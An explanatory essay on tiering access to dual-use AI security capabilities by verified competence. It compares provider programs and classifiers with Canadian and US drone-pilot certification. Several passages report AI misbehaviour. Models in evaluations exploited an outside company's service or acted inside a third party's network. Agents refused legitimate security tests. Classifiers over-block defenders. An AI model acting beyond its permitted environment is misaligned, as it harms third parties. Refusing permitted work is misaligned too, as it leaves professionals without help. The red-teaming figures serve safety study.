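# Tiered access to AI capabilities based on verified user competence

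## What it means to make access depend on competence

Tiered access to an AI system lets different users do different things with it. Each tier has its own entry conditions and list of allowed activities. Anyone may use the lowest tier, and users move up by proving something to the provider, such as their legal name, employer or qualifications. Access depends on competence when users must prove they have the skill or knowledge for a task, through an exam, a practical test, a certificate or a work record. Aviation regulators have sorted drone pilots this way for years. AI companies adopted the idea more recently, mainly for dual-use capabilities (those that can be used for both protection and harm) in computer security and biology.

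A drone pilot who inspects power lines may want to fly the aircraft over the next ridge, where she will lose sight of it. Regulators call this flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) and do not allow beginners to do it, because a pilot who cannot see the drone also cannot see a low-flying helicopter in its path. To get permission, she has to show more than a hobbyist does, perhaps by passing a harder exam or by explaining to the regulator how she will keep the flight safe.

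A security tester may need to check whether a client's website, built with the widely used programming toolkit React, is protected against a critical flaw that React's developers announced in December 2025. The client has installed the fix, and the direct way to test it is to try an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what it should not. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the responses to a request for one. GPT-5.5 refuses when the request comes from an ordinary account, and offers a version scanner or rules for searching the server's logs. It gives an account that OpenAI has vetted a working exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. GPT-5.5 declines a follow-up request to run the exploit against a live web address, even for the vetted account. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model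 that OpenAI gave to a smaller group, complies.

### Four things a gate can check

OpenAI writes that wider access will require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. That list omits skill, which is almost the only criterion for the drone pilot. Deciding whether a user is trustworthy involves at least four questions, each needing different evidence.

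Identity is the easiest attribute to verify. The provider can usually check it once, with a passport or a company login, and then has a name to bar or report if something goes wrong. Competence takes more work to verify, but it is also an attribute of the person and tends to last. A pilot who passed a hard exam last year can probably still fly this year.

Authority, unlike competence, belongs to the particular job. Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and without that permission the same actions are a break-in. The permission covers particular machines for a particular period, so a provider that checked it in March may not know whether it still holds in June. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe a user who claims to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asks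 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test a Wikipedia login page. Claude Code refuses because it cannot verify the authorisation. The researchers think this refusal was appropriate, but they point out that an agent that always behaved this way would be useless to professionals. They conclude that AI agents cannot reliably verify authority at all.

The researchers propose judging the target instead of the user. Agents would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, always allow attacks on obvious practice targets, and decide the rest from context. Most security work falls into the last group, so this narrows the problem without solving it. Agents also judged targets poorly. In tests on eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every exercise on crude demonstration pages that carried a real site's address, but refused none when the same kinds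 of flaw were placed in a relayed copy of a real site. In the realistic setting, agents inspected the site first and then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs. Checks of authority should therefore not rely on the model's own impression of the situation.

No document certifies a user's intent. Users can state a purpose, but Wybitul (2025) observes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that context users supply themselves is easy to fabricate. Providers have to infer intent from the user's record, choice of target, or behavior after gaining access.

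People often have some of these four without the others. A licensed pilot with an excellent record may have no clearance for the airspace she is about to enter. The administrator of a small firm is entitled to probe the firm's own server but may well knock it offline. A student can be honest and fully identified but unskilled. A skilled tester with a genuine employer can copy a client's data for sale, so access control can fail even when identity, competence and authority are all in order. Checking only one of the four is reasonable when it tracks the danger in question.

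### Harm by accident and harm by misuse

Most drone incidents are accidents. A pilot misjudges the battery, loses the radio link or drifts into an aircraft's flight path. Training makes these mistakes rarer, which is the straightforward reason to require competence in aviation.

Accidents happen in security testing too, and some recent ones involved specialists. IBM recounts a test, run by the cybersecurity firm Irregular, in which a configuration error gave one of Meta's models unintended internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that models in one of its own evaluations had acted inside the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and affected other third parties. Neither team seems likely to have lacked people who understand exploits. In the Meta case, the mistake was in isolating the test environment,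 which takes a different skill from writing exploits. An exam meant to prevent accidents can therefore test the wrong skill.

In misuse, the user wants to cause damage, and skill helps them do it rather than prevent it. An expert attacker knows which targets are worth attacking, can tell a real vulnerability from a spurious one, and can fix the steps the model gets wrong. A competence requirement does not stop such a person and may give them access.

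A competence gate might still help against misuse. Earning a qualification takes months and leaves a name on file, and a working professional has a livelihood to lose. But these deterrents depend more on being identifiable and having time and a livelihood at stake than on skill, and a provider could get some of them more easily in other ways. A better reason concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. If a model gives the most uplift to people who could not otherwise mount an attack, then excluding unskilled users keeps out the people it would make newly dangerous. If it mostly speeds up people who are already skilled, the same gate admits the users who could do the most harm with it. I think this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between software exploits and laboratory biology.

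The question for any competence requirement, in aviation or software, is whether proof of skill reduces harm from misuse or only from accidents.

### How a provider varies what a model does

A drone will usually take off whether or not its pilot has permission. An AI provider can enforce access rules more easily because it runs the model on its own computers and can decide which capabilities each account gets.

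Part of the control is built into the model during training, when the developer teaches it to decline certain requests. The user sees a refusal as an ordinary reply, often with a safer alternative. Because refusing is learned behaviour, the provider cannot simply switch it off for one customer.

A safety classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic says the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, sort security work into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, offer far more to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and exploit development. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use includes debugging and installing patches. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who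 is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot determine either from text, and the company said it expected to block the whole category until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors.

Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. It calls this range of blocked requests the safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. As a result, some requests from honest users are refused. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) notes that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and it counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

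In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security researcher describes a classifier block that appeared as an error message in Claude Code, with a link to an application form and a suggestion to try an older model. The researcher applied and was approved for dual-use work a few days later. Because the classifier is separate from the model, a provider can lift it for chosen accounts. Anthropic was already doing this for some customers in 2025, after manually reviewing whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policy and how well it protected its information. Its account of that review does not mention a test of skill.

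The provider can also train a separate model, not necessarily a more capable one, and give it to fewer people. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test.

Figures for a later generation of models show that a tier's effect depends heavily on whether it changes the safeguards or the model's training. OpenAI tracks how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. According to The Next Web, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, a tier for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained for such requests, completed 95.0%. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* explains that Blue removes the guardrails around the model, but the model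 itself can still refuse. Nearly all of the difference on these requests therefore came from training. The measure covers only the most attack-like work, so it is weak evidence of how useful Blue is for reviewing code or analysing malware.

Both companies now combine these levers. OpenAI divides its Daybreak programme into Blue and a more permissive Red, and for its newest models only Red reduces refusals. Anthropic split its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October 2026. Neither arrangement covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Oathout and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,849 misuse prompts, and the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model.

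### Three earlier proposals

The idea behind these programmes predates them. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers can let people use a powerful model without giving them the means to copy or alter it, and that developers had been wrong to focus on which information to publish and which to withhold. Keeping the model in the cloud makes this practical, since the developer can monitor its use, change the rules and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, for which OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others and judged the rest case by case.

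Structured access aims to prevent harm, "whether intentional or unintentional". Its conditions concern who the user is and what the system will be used for. Shevlane mentions tiers for different types of actors, and suggests that a developer worried about its model being used for medical diagnosis could vet users and reject anyone who wanted it for that purpose. A doctor would presumably be rejected too, since the scheme does not assess users' skill at the task.

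The "AI driver's licence", proposed in 2024, would require anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system to first take a course in safe and ethical use, pass an online test and show valid identification. The whole process would take about five to twelve hours. An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit them. Access would thus depend on identity and a modest amount of knowledge. One licence would cover all advanced systems, with no higher classes for riskier ones.

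The plan's supporters hoped it would reduce malicious use as well as careless use, but it is weak against the malicious kind. A ten-hour course might well stop office staff from entering confidential records into a chatbot, but it seems unlikely to deter a criminal. The supporters considered background checks, the one element aimed at intent, but left them out because they would add cost and delay. Yet they also cited research which found that controlling who may own a gun works better than controlling which guns people may own, and that finding supports including the checks.

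A 2025 report on computer security proposes "differential access", which is designed around the needs of defenders. It assumes that attackers will get capable tools anyway, through open models, theft or their own development, so a developer who locks everyone out leaves defenders worse off. Fewer people should have access to more dangerous capabilities, but some defenders always should. In the report's sample scheme, large security vendors and operating system makers get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors and independent researchers could use a model to build a demonstration exploit but not to plan a campaign against a named target, and everyone else keeps the ordinary safeguards.

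The scheme ranks defenders by maturity and criticality. Maturity is the closer of the two to competence, but it mostly describes an organisation: its security record, its controls, and whether it has staff who can use the tools. Criticality measures how much damage would follow if the organisation went down, not skill. An energy company with few security specialists can therefore rank above a brilliant freelance researcher. The company would still have to meet a baseline of security and oversight. Under the report's proposal, technical help and products that specialist vendors build and run for the company would make up for its missing expertise.

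## Canada: drone permissions earned step by step through training

Transport Canada, the country's aviation regulator, issues three drone pilot certificates, called Basic, Advanced and Level 1 Complex, and each allows riskier flights than the one before. A 14-year-old can earn the Basic certificate by passing one online exam. The Level 1 Complex certificate lets pilots fly drones they cannot see. It requires two exams, 20 hours of classes and a practical test, and pilots must also fly for an organisation that holds its own certificate.

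Transport Canada built this system in stages. Before 2019, commercial drone pilots had to apply for a Special Flight Operations Certificate, which officials granted case by case. In 2019, new rules introduced the Basic and Advanced certificates for flights within sight, but pilots still had to apply each time they wanted to fly out of sight. Transport Canada approved more than 335 lower-risk applications and used that experience to write general rules, published in the Canada Gazette as *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2025). The part that covers out-of-sight flights took effect on 4 November 2025.

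### The three certificates

| | Basic | Advanced | Level 1 Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Compulsory classes | None | None | 20 hours |
| Online exams | 35 questions | 50 questions | The Advanced exam, then another of 50 questions |
| Practical flight review | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government fees, 2025 (Canadian dollars) | Exam fee only | $10 exam, $25 certificate | $10 and $50 exams, $125 certificate |
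| Flights it opens | In sight, away from bystanders, airports and controlled airspace | In sight near people or in controlled airspace; heavier drones; short out-of-sight flights close to a structure | Out of sight, at low altitude, over thinly populated land |

Candidates have 90 minutes to take the Basic exam and need 65% to pass, according to Transport Canada's *Take a drone pilot online exam*. The second Transport Canada exam for Level 1 Complex has 50 questions, the same time limit and a pass mark of 80%. Candidates who fail either exam can retake it after 24 hours, as many times as they like, if they pay the fee each time.

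A Basic pilot must stay out of controlled airspace, which air traffic controllers manage. According to Legal Line, a legal information site, the pilot must also keep the drone more than 30 metres from bystanders, never fly it over them, and keep it at least three nautical miles from airports and one from heliports.

The *Canadian Aviation Regulations* let Advanced pilots exceed most of these limits under certain conditions. The manufacturer must have declared that the drone model meets the technical standard for the flight. In controlled airspace, the pilot also needs authorisation from air traffic services, who may ask for the flight's time and boundaries and what the drone will do if it loses its radio link.

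The 2025 rules let Advanced pilots do more without taking another exam. They may now fly drones of up to 150 kg within sight, or fly a smaller drone out of their own sight while an observer watches the surrounding sky. Transport Canada first proposed that these observers also hold the Advanced certificate. Commenters called this excessive, and after reconsidering what an observer needs to know, the department required only the Basic certificate.

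Level 1 Complex pilots may fly without anyone seeing the drone, as long as they stay in uncontrolled airspace, at or below 400 feet, and more than five nautical miles from any listed aerodrome. Drones of up to 150 kg may fly more than a kilometre from any populated area, defined as one with more than five people per square kilometre. Only drones of 25 kg or less may fly closer, or over areas with up to 25 people per square kilometre, and Transport Canada must first accept the maker's plan for proving that the design is safe.

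The certificates don't depend on why someone wants to fly, so a pilot with a harmful purpose could earn all three. Hobbyists asked for simpler rules of their own during the consultation, but Transport Canada refused because it considers the danger to depend on the aircraft's size and where it flies, whether the flight is for fun or for profit.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority similarly grades drone pilots by numbered Remote Pilot Competence levels. The lowest level covers flights within the pilot's sight, and higher levels cover more difficult flights beyond it.

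### What the flight review tests

The two upper certificates require a flight review, an in-person practical test that commercial drone pilots in the United States do not have to take. The reviewer starts by checking the candidate's identity, which matters because every earlier step, including the classes, can be done online.

The candidate then must show that she can plan a flight, survey the site, take off, land and carry out her emergency procedures. For Level 1 Complex, the review also covers the technical side of the aircraft and its supporting systems. A multiple-choice exam can test whether she knows that a pilot should survey the site, but not whether she will notice the guy wire next to her landing spot or land safely in a crosswind. The government's cost estimates allow 45 minutes for the review, which is enough to catch someone who cannot control the aircraft but probably too short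 to show how a candidate copes with rare failures.

Reviewers affiliated with flight schools conduct the reviews, not Transport Canada. The *Canadian Aviation Regulations* require them to be at least 18, to have held an Advanced or Level 1 Complex certificate for six months, and to pass a separate exam. Anyone who reviews Level 1 Complex candidates must hold that certificate, but the six months can all be on the Advanced certificate, so a pilot could begin examining others for out-of-sight flight soon after qualifying for it.

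The schools declare their own compliance with the training standard. Transport Canada does not certify them, and in its newsletter, *Drone Zone* (2025), it reminded them not to claim that it does. Reviewers have some incentive to be lenient, since candidates pay them and some will have trained at the reviewer's school. Commenters on the draft rules asked for a certification process for schools and more oversight. Transport Canada declined to certify schools, arguing that their declarations and the reviewers' ties to them were enough, and promised to address oversight in its inspection plan. The arrangement does provide capacity. By June 2026 Canada had 1,357 flight reviewers and 284 schools, far more than a government department would be likely to staff.

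### Why the organisation needs a certificate too

A Level 1 Complex pilot may fly a drone out of sight only under an RPAS Operator Certificate (RPAS stands for remotely piloted aircraft system, the official term for a drone and its controls). The holder can be a company, a public body or the pilot. Transport Canada reasons that some risks in these flights do not come from the pilot. Larger fleets need more maintenance, bigger teams need common procedures, and long flights over wide areas leave more time for something to go wrong.

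The holder must name an accountable executive and someone responsible for maintenance, write an operations manual, and set up processes for finding hazards and investigating incidents. One person can fill both roles in a small business. The *Canadian Aviation Regulations* also require annual training and a process for assessing each trainee's competence.

Officials check very little of this in advance. Transport Canada's *Apply for an RPAS Operator Certificate (RPOC)* explains that applicants declare online that they meet the requirements, pay the fee and get the certificate immediately. Inspections come later, and fines can reach $1,000 for individuals and $5,000 for corporations. On the same page, Transport Canada warns applicants to check that the certificate is worth the burden. The government estimated that the full work takes about 490 hours to set up and 1,079 hours a year, but that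 operators already did more than nine-tenths of it under the old case-by-case permissions.

At the end of March 2026, Transport Canada's *Drone Zone* (2026) counted 460 active operator certificates but only 433 Level 1 Complex pilot certificates. Many holders are probably one-person businesses, and some must have signed up before they had a qualified pilot. The number of operator certificates is therefore weak evidence of how many organisations are ready to fly.

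### From a first flight to a power line

Suppose a woman buys a one-kilogram drone. She registers it for $10, passes the Basic exam and practises over empty fields. The Advanced certificate does not require the Basic one, but the Basic certificate lets her fly on her own from the start.

An electricity company then wants her to photograph equipment beside an airport, so she needs the Advanced certificate. The government estimates nine hours for the exam. The flight review takes another 45 minutes and costs about $257, which goes to the reviewer. She can now also make "sheltered" flights, in which the drone is out of sight but stays within 61 metres of a building or structure, no more than 30 metres above it, and within two nautical miles of her. This might cover a short stretch of power line, but when commenters asked whether power lines count as structures, Transport Canada left the answer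 to later guidance.

To follow the line over several ridges, she needs Level 1 Complex. She attends 20 hours of classes, which the government assumes will cost $755 and take 24 hours of her time with preparation. Studying for and taking the second exam takes about nine hours, and the second flight review takes 45 minutes and costs about $262.

If she passes everything the first time, the Advanced and Level 1 Complex certificates together take about 43.5 hours and cost $1,484. An operator certificate for her own business adds $125. At the government's assumed wage of $60.36 an hour, her time is worth about $2,600, which is more than the fees.

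These are low estimates, mainly because they leave out practice flying. The regulations set no minimum flying hours for any of the certificates. Schools that teach practical skills charge more and take longer. XGuard Academy's *Transport Canada Certified Drone Pilot Training* lists supervised flights with an Advanced flight review from $699. Selkirk College's *Drone Technologies* programme for complex operations has 90 hours of instruction and 35 hours of field training.

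Even with her certificates, she has to check population maps along the route, look for local events and survey the site before each flight. Ground visibility must be at least three miles. She also needs a way to detect other aircraft, either a system that its manufacturer has declared suitable or observers who watch the sky. The sensors that stop many consumer drones from hitting trees do not qualify, because they work only at short range. If the line runs within five nautical miles of a listed aerodrome, she still has to apply for a Special Flight Operations Certificate, with a detailed plan, a risk assessment and a fee of $2,000.

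### Keeping a certificate current

None of the three certificates expires, but a pilot loses the right to use hers if she goes 24 months without refreshing her knowledge. This recency requirement suits a competence certificate, since skill fades with disuse and the rules change. She can meet it with another flight review, a seminar endorsed by Transport Canada, or any of the three exams. Even a pilot who flies drones out of sight can stay current by passing the 35-question Basic exam.

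The easiest way to meet the recency requirement is a free questionnaire, Transport Canada's *2026-2027 Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Pilot Recency Requirements*. It has 30 questions for everyone and five more for Level 1 Complex pilots. Topics include the abbreviation for icing in a forecast and the definition of a sparsely populated area, and the answers are on the same page. Pilots sign a statement of completion and keep it for 24 months in case an inspector asks for it. The questionnaire may well remind them of rules they have forgotten, but it cannot show whether their handling has deteriorated. The annual training that operators must run is a stricter recurring check, and it applies only to out-of-sight flights.

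Transport Canada originally planned a medical standard for Level 1 Complex pilots as well. Commenters objected that it could exclude people with mental illness and that many Canadians have no family doctor. The department dropped the standard, relying instead on existing rules about fatigue and substance use and on the operator's safety processes.

### How many pilots hold each certificate

Transport Canada reports that by 10 June 2026 it had issued 138,305 Basic certificates, 22,290 Advanced and 600 Level 1 Complex. These are counts of certificates, not active pilots, and one person may hold more than one. The steep drop fits with each certificate taking more to earn than the last. It also reflects lower demand, since most drone buyers never need to fly out of sight, and the fact that the top certificate is new.

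That certificate is spreading faster than the government expected. Transport Canada had issued 249 by 17 December 2025, and the number more than doubled over the next six months. The forecast behind the 2025 rules was 766 new Level 1 Complex pilots by 2034, and by June 2026 the number of certificates issued had already passed three-quarters of that. Uptake would probably have been slower if cost and training were deterring most of the people who needed this permission.

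Transport Canada's regular counts do not include pass rates. The 2025 forecast assumed 2,621 Level 1 Complex exams for those 766 new pilots, or about 3.4 exams per new pilot. This suggests that officials expected many candidates to fail at least once and use the unlimited retakes.

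## The United States: one exam, individual waivers and a rule to replace them

The United States has only one certificate for people who fly drones for work, whereas Canada has three for drone pilots. Pilots earn the US certificate by passing a multiple-choice exam, and no examiner watches them fly. To fly a drone out of sight, they or their employer must get a waiver, which lets one operator depart from a stated rule under set conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator, decides these requests one at a time. In August 2025 it proposed a general rule for out-of-sight flights, called Part 108. Under this rule, the FAA would judge the organisation running the flights and no longer require a pilot certificate for them.

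### What the exam proves

The FAA finalised Part 107, its rules for drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg), in 2016 and amended them in 2021 to allow some flights over people and at night, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. Candidates for the pilot certificate must be at least 16. They answer 60 questions on subjects such as weather, airspace and the drone's load limits, and need 70% to pass. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks applicants before the FAA issues the certificate.

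Candidates sit the exam at a testing centre, so it is harder to have someone else take it for them than in Canada, where every exam is online. But Part 107 has no equivalent of Canada's flight review, so someone who has never flown a drone can pass.

The certificate allows flights within the pilot's sight, by day or night, generally no higher than 400 feet and no faster than 100 miles per hour. Visibility must be at least three miles. Pilots may fly only one drone at a time, and may fly over people only if the drone fits one of four safety categories. Controlled airspace requires separate authorisation. An American pilot can request it after passing the written exam, while a Canadian pilot first needs the Advanced certificate, which requires a flight review.

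Pilots once had to pass a knowledge test every 24 months to keep flying. According to a January 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, the FAA began accepting recurrent training instead in 2021. The FAA offers the training online, so a pilot may never take a second supervised exam.

### What a waiver applicant has to show

The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* lists the rules that applicants can ask the agency to waive, including the requirements to keep the drone in sight, fly only one at a time, and stay within height and speed limits. Applicants can also ask to fly over people or moving vehicles with a drone that does not fit the safety categories. The pilot certificate requirement is not on the list, so everyone who flies under a waiver must still pass the exam.

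The main part of the application is a written safety explanation. The applicant gives the location, maximum height, type of airspace and kind of area below. She describes the drone's size, speed and range, and explains how she will stop it from straying, for example with a geofence, a software boundary that the drone will not cross. She must also say what could go wrong and how she would deal with it.

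The FAA asks waiver applicants how much experience the pilot will have, what training the rest of the team will get, how the team will keep its skills up, and how the person responsible for the waiver will know that they are competent. If the applicant plans to test them, she explains how she will run and document the tests.

A waiver applicant proposes her own standard, and FAA officials decide whether it is high enough for the flight. This is a form of performance-based approval, in which a regulator grants permission if the applicant shows that she can achieve a safety result, by whatever means. She can make up for modest flying experience with a safer route, better equipment or more observers, but the outcome is hard to predict because the FAA does not set a pass mark for any of these.

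According to the FAA's *Waiver Application Instructions*, applicants must provide evidence in proportion to the relief they request and should apply at least 90 days before the first flight. The agency tries to decide within 90 days, but complex or incomplete applications can take longer. If an applicant does not answer a request for more information within 30 days, the agency cancels the application and the applicant has to start again. An operator who wants to fly in controlled airspace must apply separately for that after receiving the waiver.

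Applicants for out-of-sight flights usually find it hardest to show how the drone will avoid other aircraft. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), most approved applicants rely on ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), a system in which an aircraft transmits its position at least once a second. A receiver on the drone or on the ground picks up the signal, and the operator or the drone's software steers away. Some aircraft, including many gliders and some crop dusters, do not transmit, so some operators also use cameras, ground radar or microphones that pick up engine noise. GAO found at least one approved waiver for each of these technologies.

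An approved waiver comes with conditions, and breaking them can count as breaking the rule the FAA waived. A common type of waiver limits the drone to the space just above trees or buildings, where other aircraft rarely fly. Police1, a news site for police officers, describes one that keeps the drone within 50 feet of the highest obstacle. Police forces and commercial pilots can both apply for it.

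### One electricity company's waiver

In July 2022 the electricity company Evergy, a partner in an FAA trial programme run with the Kansas transport department, received a waiver to fly drones out of sight throughout the state. Under the FAA's conditions, Evergy must fly below 300 feet, in sparsely populated areas and uncontrolled airspace, and within the easements of its own transmission lines, the strips of land where it has the right to build and maintain them.

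Each condition reduces the harm a mistake could do. Pilots of small planes and helicopters have good reason to keep away from power lines, and the height limit keeps the drone low, so a collision is less likely. Few people live under the route, so a drone that falls will probably hit grass. Uncontrolled airspace keeps the drone away from the traffic around busy airports.

None of these conditions concerns the pilot's skill. An applicant today would have to answer the FAA's questions about training and experience, and the company's pilots need the ordinary Part 107 certificate. But the published limits would make the flights fairly safe even with an average pilot, which is probably why the FAA could approve flights across a whole state at once.

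The Canadian power-line pilot could use her certificate on any route that met the general rules, and could take it to another employer. Evergy's waiver belongs to the company and covers only its own lines. If one of its pilots left to inspect pipelines for another firm, that firm would need its own waiver, despite her experience.

### How many applications succeed

Between fiscal years 2019 and 2021, the FAA received 17,098 requests for Part 107 waivers, or about 5,700 a year. GAO found that the agency approved 3,492 of them (20%), partially approved 97 and denied 10,712 (63%). Applicants withdrew or the FAA cancelled the other 2,797. FAA officials said most denials were for incomplete applications.

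These figures are weak evidence about out-of-sight flight, because more than 95% of the roughly 3,600 waivers the FAA had granted by January 2020 were for flying at night, according to the training company Pilot Institute's *Part 107 Waivers*. The 2021 rule then let certified pilots fly at night without a waiver if the drone had suitable lights and the pilot had taken updated training or the updated test. Waiver systems ought to develop this way, with the regulator turning an exception into a general rule once thousands of operators have asked for it and used it safely.

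After that, flights out of the pilot's sight made up a larger share of the demand for waivers. The FAA approved 809 Part 107 waivers in 2024, 256% more than in 2023, including 203 for flights out of sight. The count comes from AUVSI, a trade association for makers and operators of uncrewed vehicles, and appears in Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, an article that argues for a new rule. GAO counted a total of more than 1,000 waivers for out-of-sight flights by December 2025.

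The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that approvals for out-of-sight operations rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. This count is much larger than the number of waivers, but the two aren't comparable because it covers several kinds of permission, including approvals under the rules for air carriers. The growth was still a problem for the FAA, with more than a million approvals forecast for 2027.

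### Why case-by-case review did not scale

GAO found that the FAA's guidance did not tell applicants exactly what the agency would accept, which would have helped them write a complete application the first time. For instance, the guidance asked for detailed procedures for avoiding collisions but gave no examples of procedures that would pass. One operator described the process as trial and error, in which the company proposes a safeguard and then finds out whether the FAA accepts it. This uncertainty makes it hard to justify spending money on a drone programme.

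FAA officials gave GAO two reasons. The industry had not yet agreed on standards for technology that detects other aircraft, so the agency was still working out how to judge it. A waiver is also legally an exception, which limits how far the FAA can standardise it. The FAA could reuse an approval for similar applicants, but the more it did so, the more the waiver would resemble a rule that the agency had not formally made.

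As a compromise, advisers to the FAA proposed publishing standard scenarios with the risks and safeguards worked out in advance. European regulators do something similar. Operators with ordinary plans could follow a scenario, and officials could spend their time on the unusual ones. The FAA agreed that this might help, but GAO found that it had taken no steps to do it.

Reviews also passed through several FAA offices. Of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed, 10 said that different offices had given them conflicting information. One office told a representative that their waiver would be approved, but another office said it would not. Another representative had a waiver for a large drone, learned that they could no longer use it, and was told to apply again. A day later, officials advised them not to reapply because another office would reject the request. The sample is small and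 the representatives are interested parties, but FAA officials also acknowledged that the process was complex and hard to follow.

Transport Canada learned from its case-by-case approvals. The FAA reviewed thousands of applications, but GAO found that it had no formal process for drawing lessons from waivers and that its database had no searchable field for identifying the complex ones. Officials said they had used lessons from waivers in writing the 2021 rule on flights over people, but could not document which ones.

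Better evidence came from BEYOND, the trial programme in which Evergy took part. Its first phase included more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them out of the pilot's sight. The U.S. Department of Transportation says the data informed the coming rule. The Inspector General criticised the programme for having too few kinds of participants and missions.

Companies that deliver packages by drone beyond the pilot's sight must follow a separate process, which suits drones even less well. They must become certified air carriers under rules written for aircraft with crews, then apply for exemptions from requirements that make no sense for drones, such as carrying flight manuals on board. By September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests for these certificates and issued them to four companies: Wing, UPS Flight Forward, Amazon and Zipline.

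GAO recommended that the FAA explain its review process to applicants. GAO later reported that the agency had still not done so, because its staff were focused on the rule that would replace most waivers for out-of-sight flights.

### Permits and certificates under Part 108

The FAA and the TSA published that rule as a joint proposal on 7 August 2025. It covers drone flights at or below 400 feet for purposes such as delivery, farming, surveying, public safety and recreation. Organisations would get permission in one of two tiers, described in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

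Operating permits are for lower-risk work, and the FAA says it could issue them promptly. They limit the number of drones, their weight and the population density of the areas they fly over. DLA Piper's *FAA Proposes Comprehensive BVLOS UAS Regulatory Framework* (2025), another law firm's summary, gives the weight limit as 55 pounds for package delivery and 1,320 pounds for agriculture. Heavier drones endanger few people on the ground when they fly over empty fields.

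An operating certificate is for larger fleets, bigger or faster drones, or flights over more people. The FAA would review the proposed operation thoroughly and supervise it more closely afterwards. The holder would need a training programme and a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and correcting hazards before they cause accidents.

| | Part 107 certificate | Out-of-sight waiver | Proposed Part 108 permit | Proposed Part 108 certificate |
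|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | A pilot | A company, public body or individual | An operator | An operator |
| What the FAA examines | Answers to a written exam | One operation's safety case | The flight area and limits on weight, fleet and population | The whole operation, in depth |
| FAA pilot certificate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the training | Nobody, beyond the exam and recurrent training | The applicant, subject to FAA approval | The operator | The operator, with a required training programme |

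Operators in both tiers would need FAA approval for the area where they plan to fly, and would have to describe its boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, and what the drones will do if they lose their radio link. Manufacturers would show that their drones meet industry standards that the FAA has accepted, so the drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates.

The proposal sorts the areas drones fly over into five categories by population density, with tighter restrictions and more safety technology required as density rises. Flights over large open-air gatherings, such as concerts and sporting events, would remain prohibited. Over areas in the densest category, and in the controlled airspace around busier airports, drones would have to detect aircraft that don't transmit their position. Elsewhere, they could rely on the positions that aircraft transmit.

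### Testing the organisation instead of the pilot

Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for overall safety and for making sure staff have the right training and knowledge. Flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene if something went wrong. Both would need to qualify through training or experience, but neither would need an FAA certificate.

The FAA's reason is that it expects Part 108 drones to fly themselves, with very little involvement from the person supervising them. In a passage of the proposal quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the agency argues that pilot certification "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS" (drone systems). The Part 107 exam's questions about weather and airspace would still be useful to a coordinator, even though she would not be steering. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice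 of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* makes the stronger argument that a human pilot would only slow down decisions when thousands of fast-moving objects are on the screen.

The FAA would still have some control over competence. According to Commercial UAV News, the agency would review and approve operators' training programmes, require them to document staff qualifications, and be able to suspend or revoke an operator's privileges if staff fell short. An employer can also judge things that a national exam cannot test, such as whether a coordinator understands the company's own software and emergency procedures.

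But the FAA would no longer have independent evidence about any individual's skill. The supervisor who decides whether a coordinator is ready is also under pressure to make deliveries. This matters more for small permit holders than for large certificate holders, whose training programmes the FAA would examine. In a two-person crop-spraying business, the supervisor would be judging a close colleague, with less FAA oversight. Canada avoids this by certifying the pilot as well as the organisation.

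Many experienced operators objected instead that the proposal would effectively rule out manual control, according to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the public comments. Coordinators would give high-level commands through simple automated systems and could not fly the drone directly, so a pilot with years of out-of-sight experience would have little chance to use that experience.

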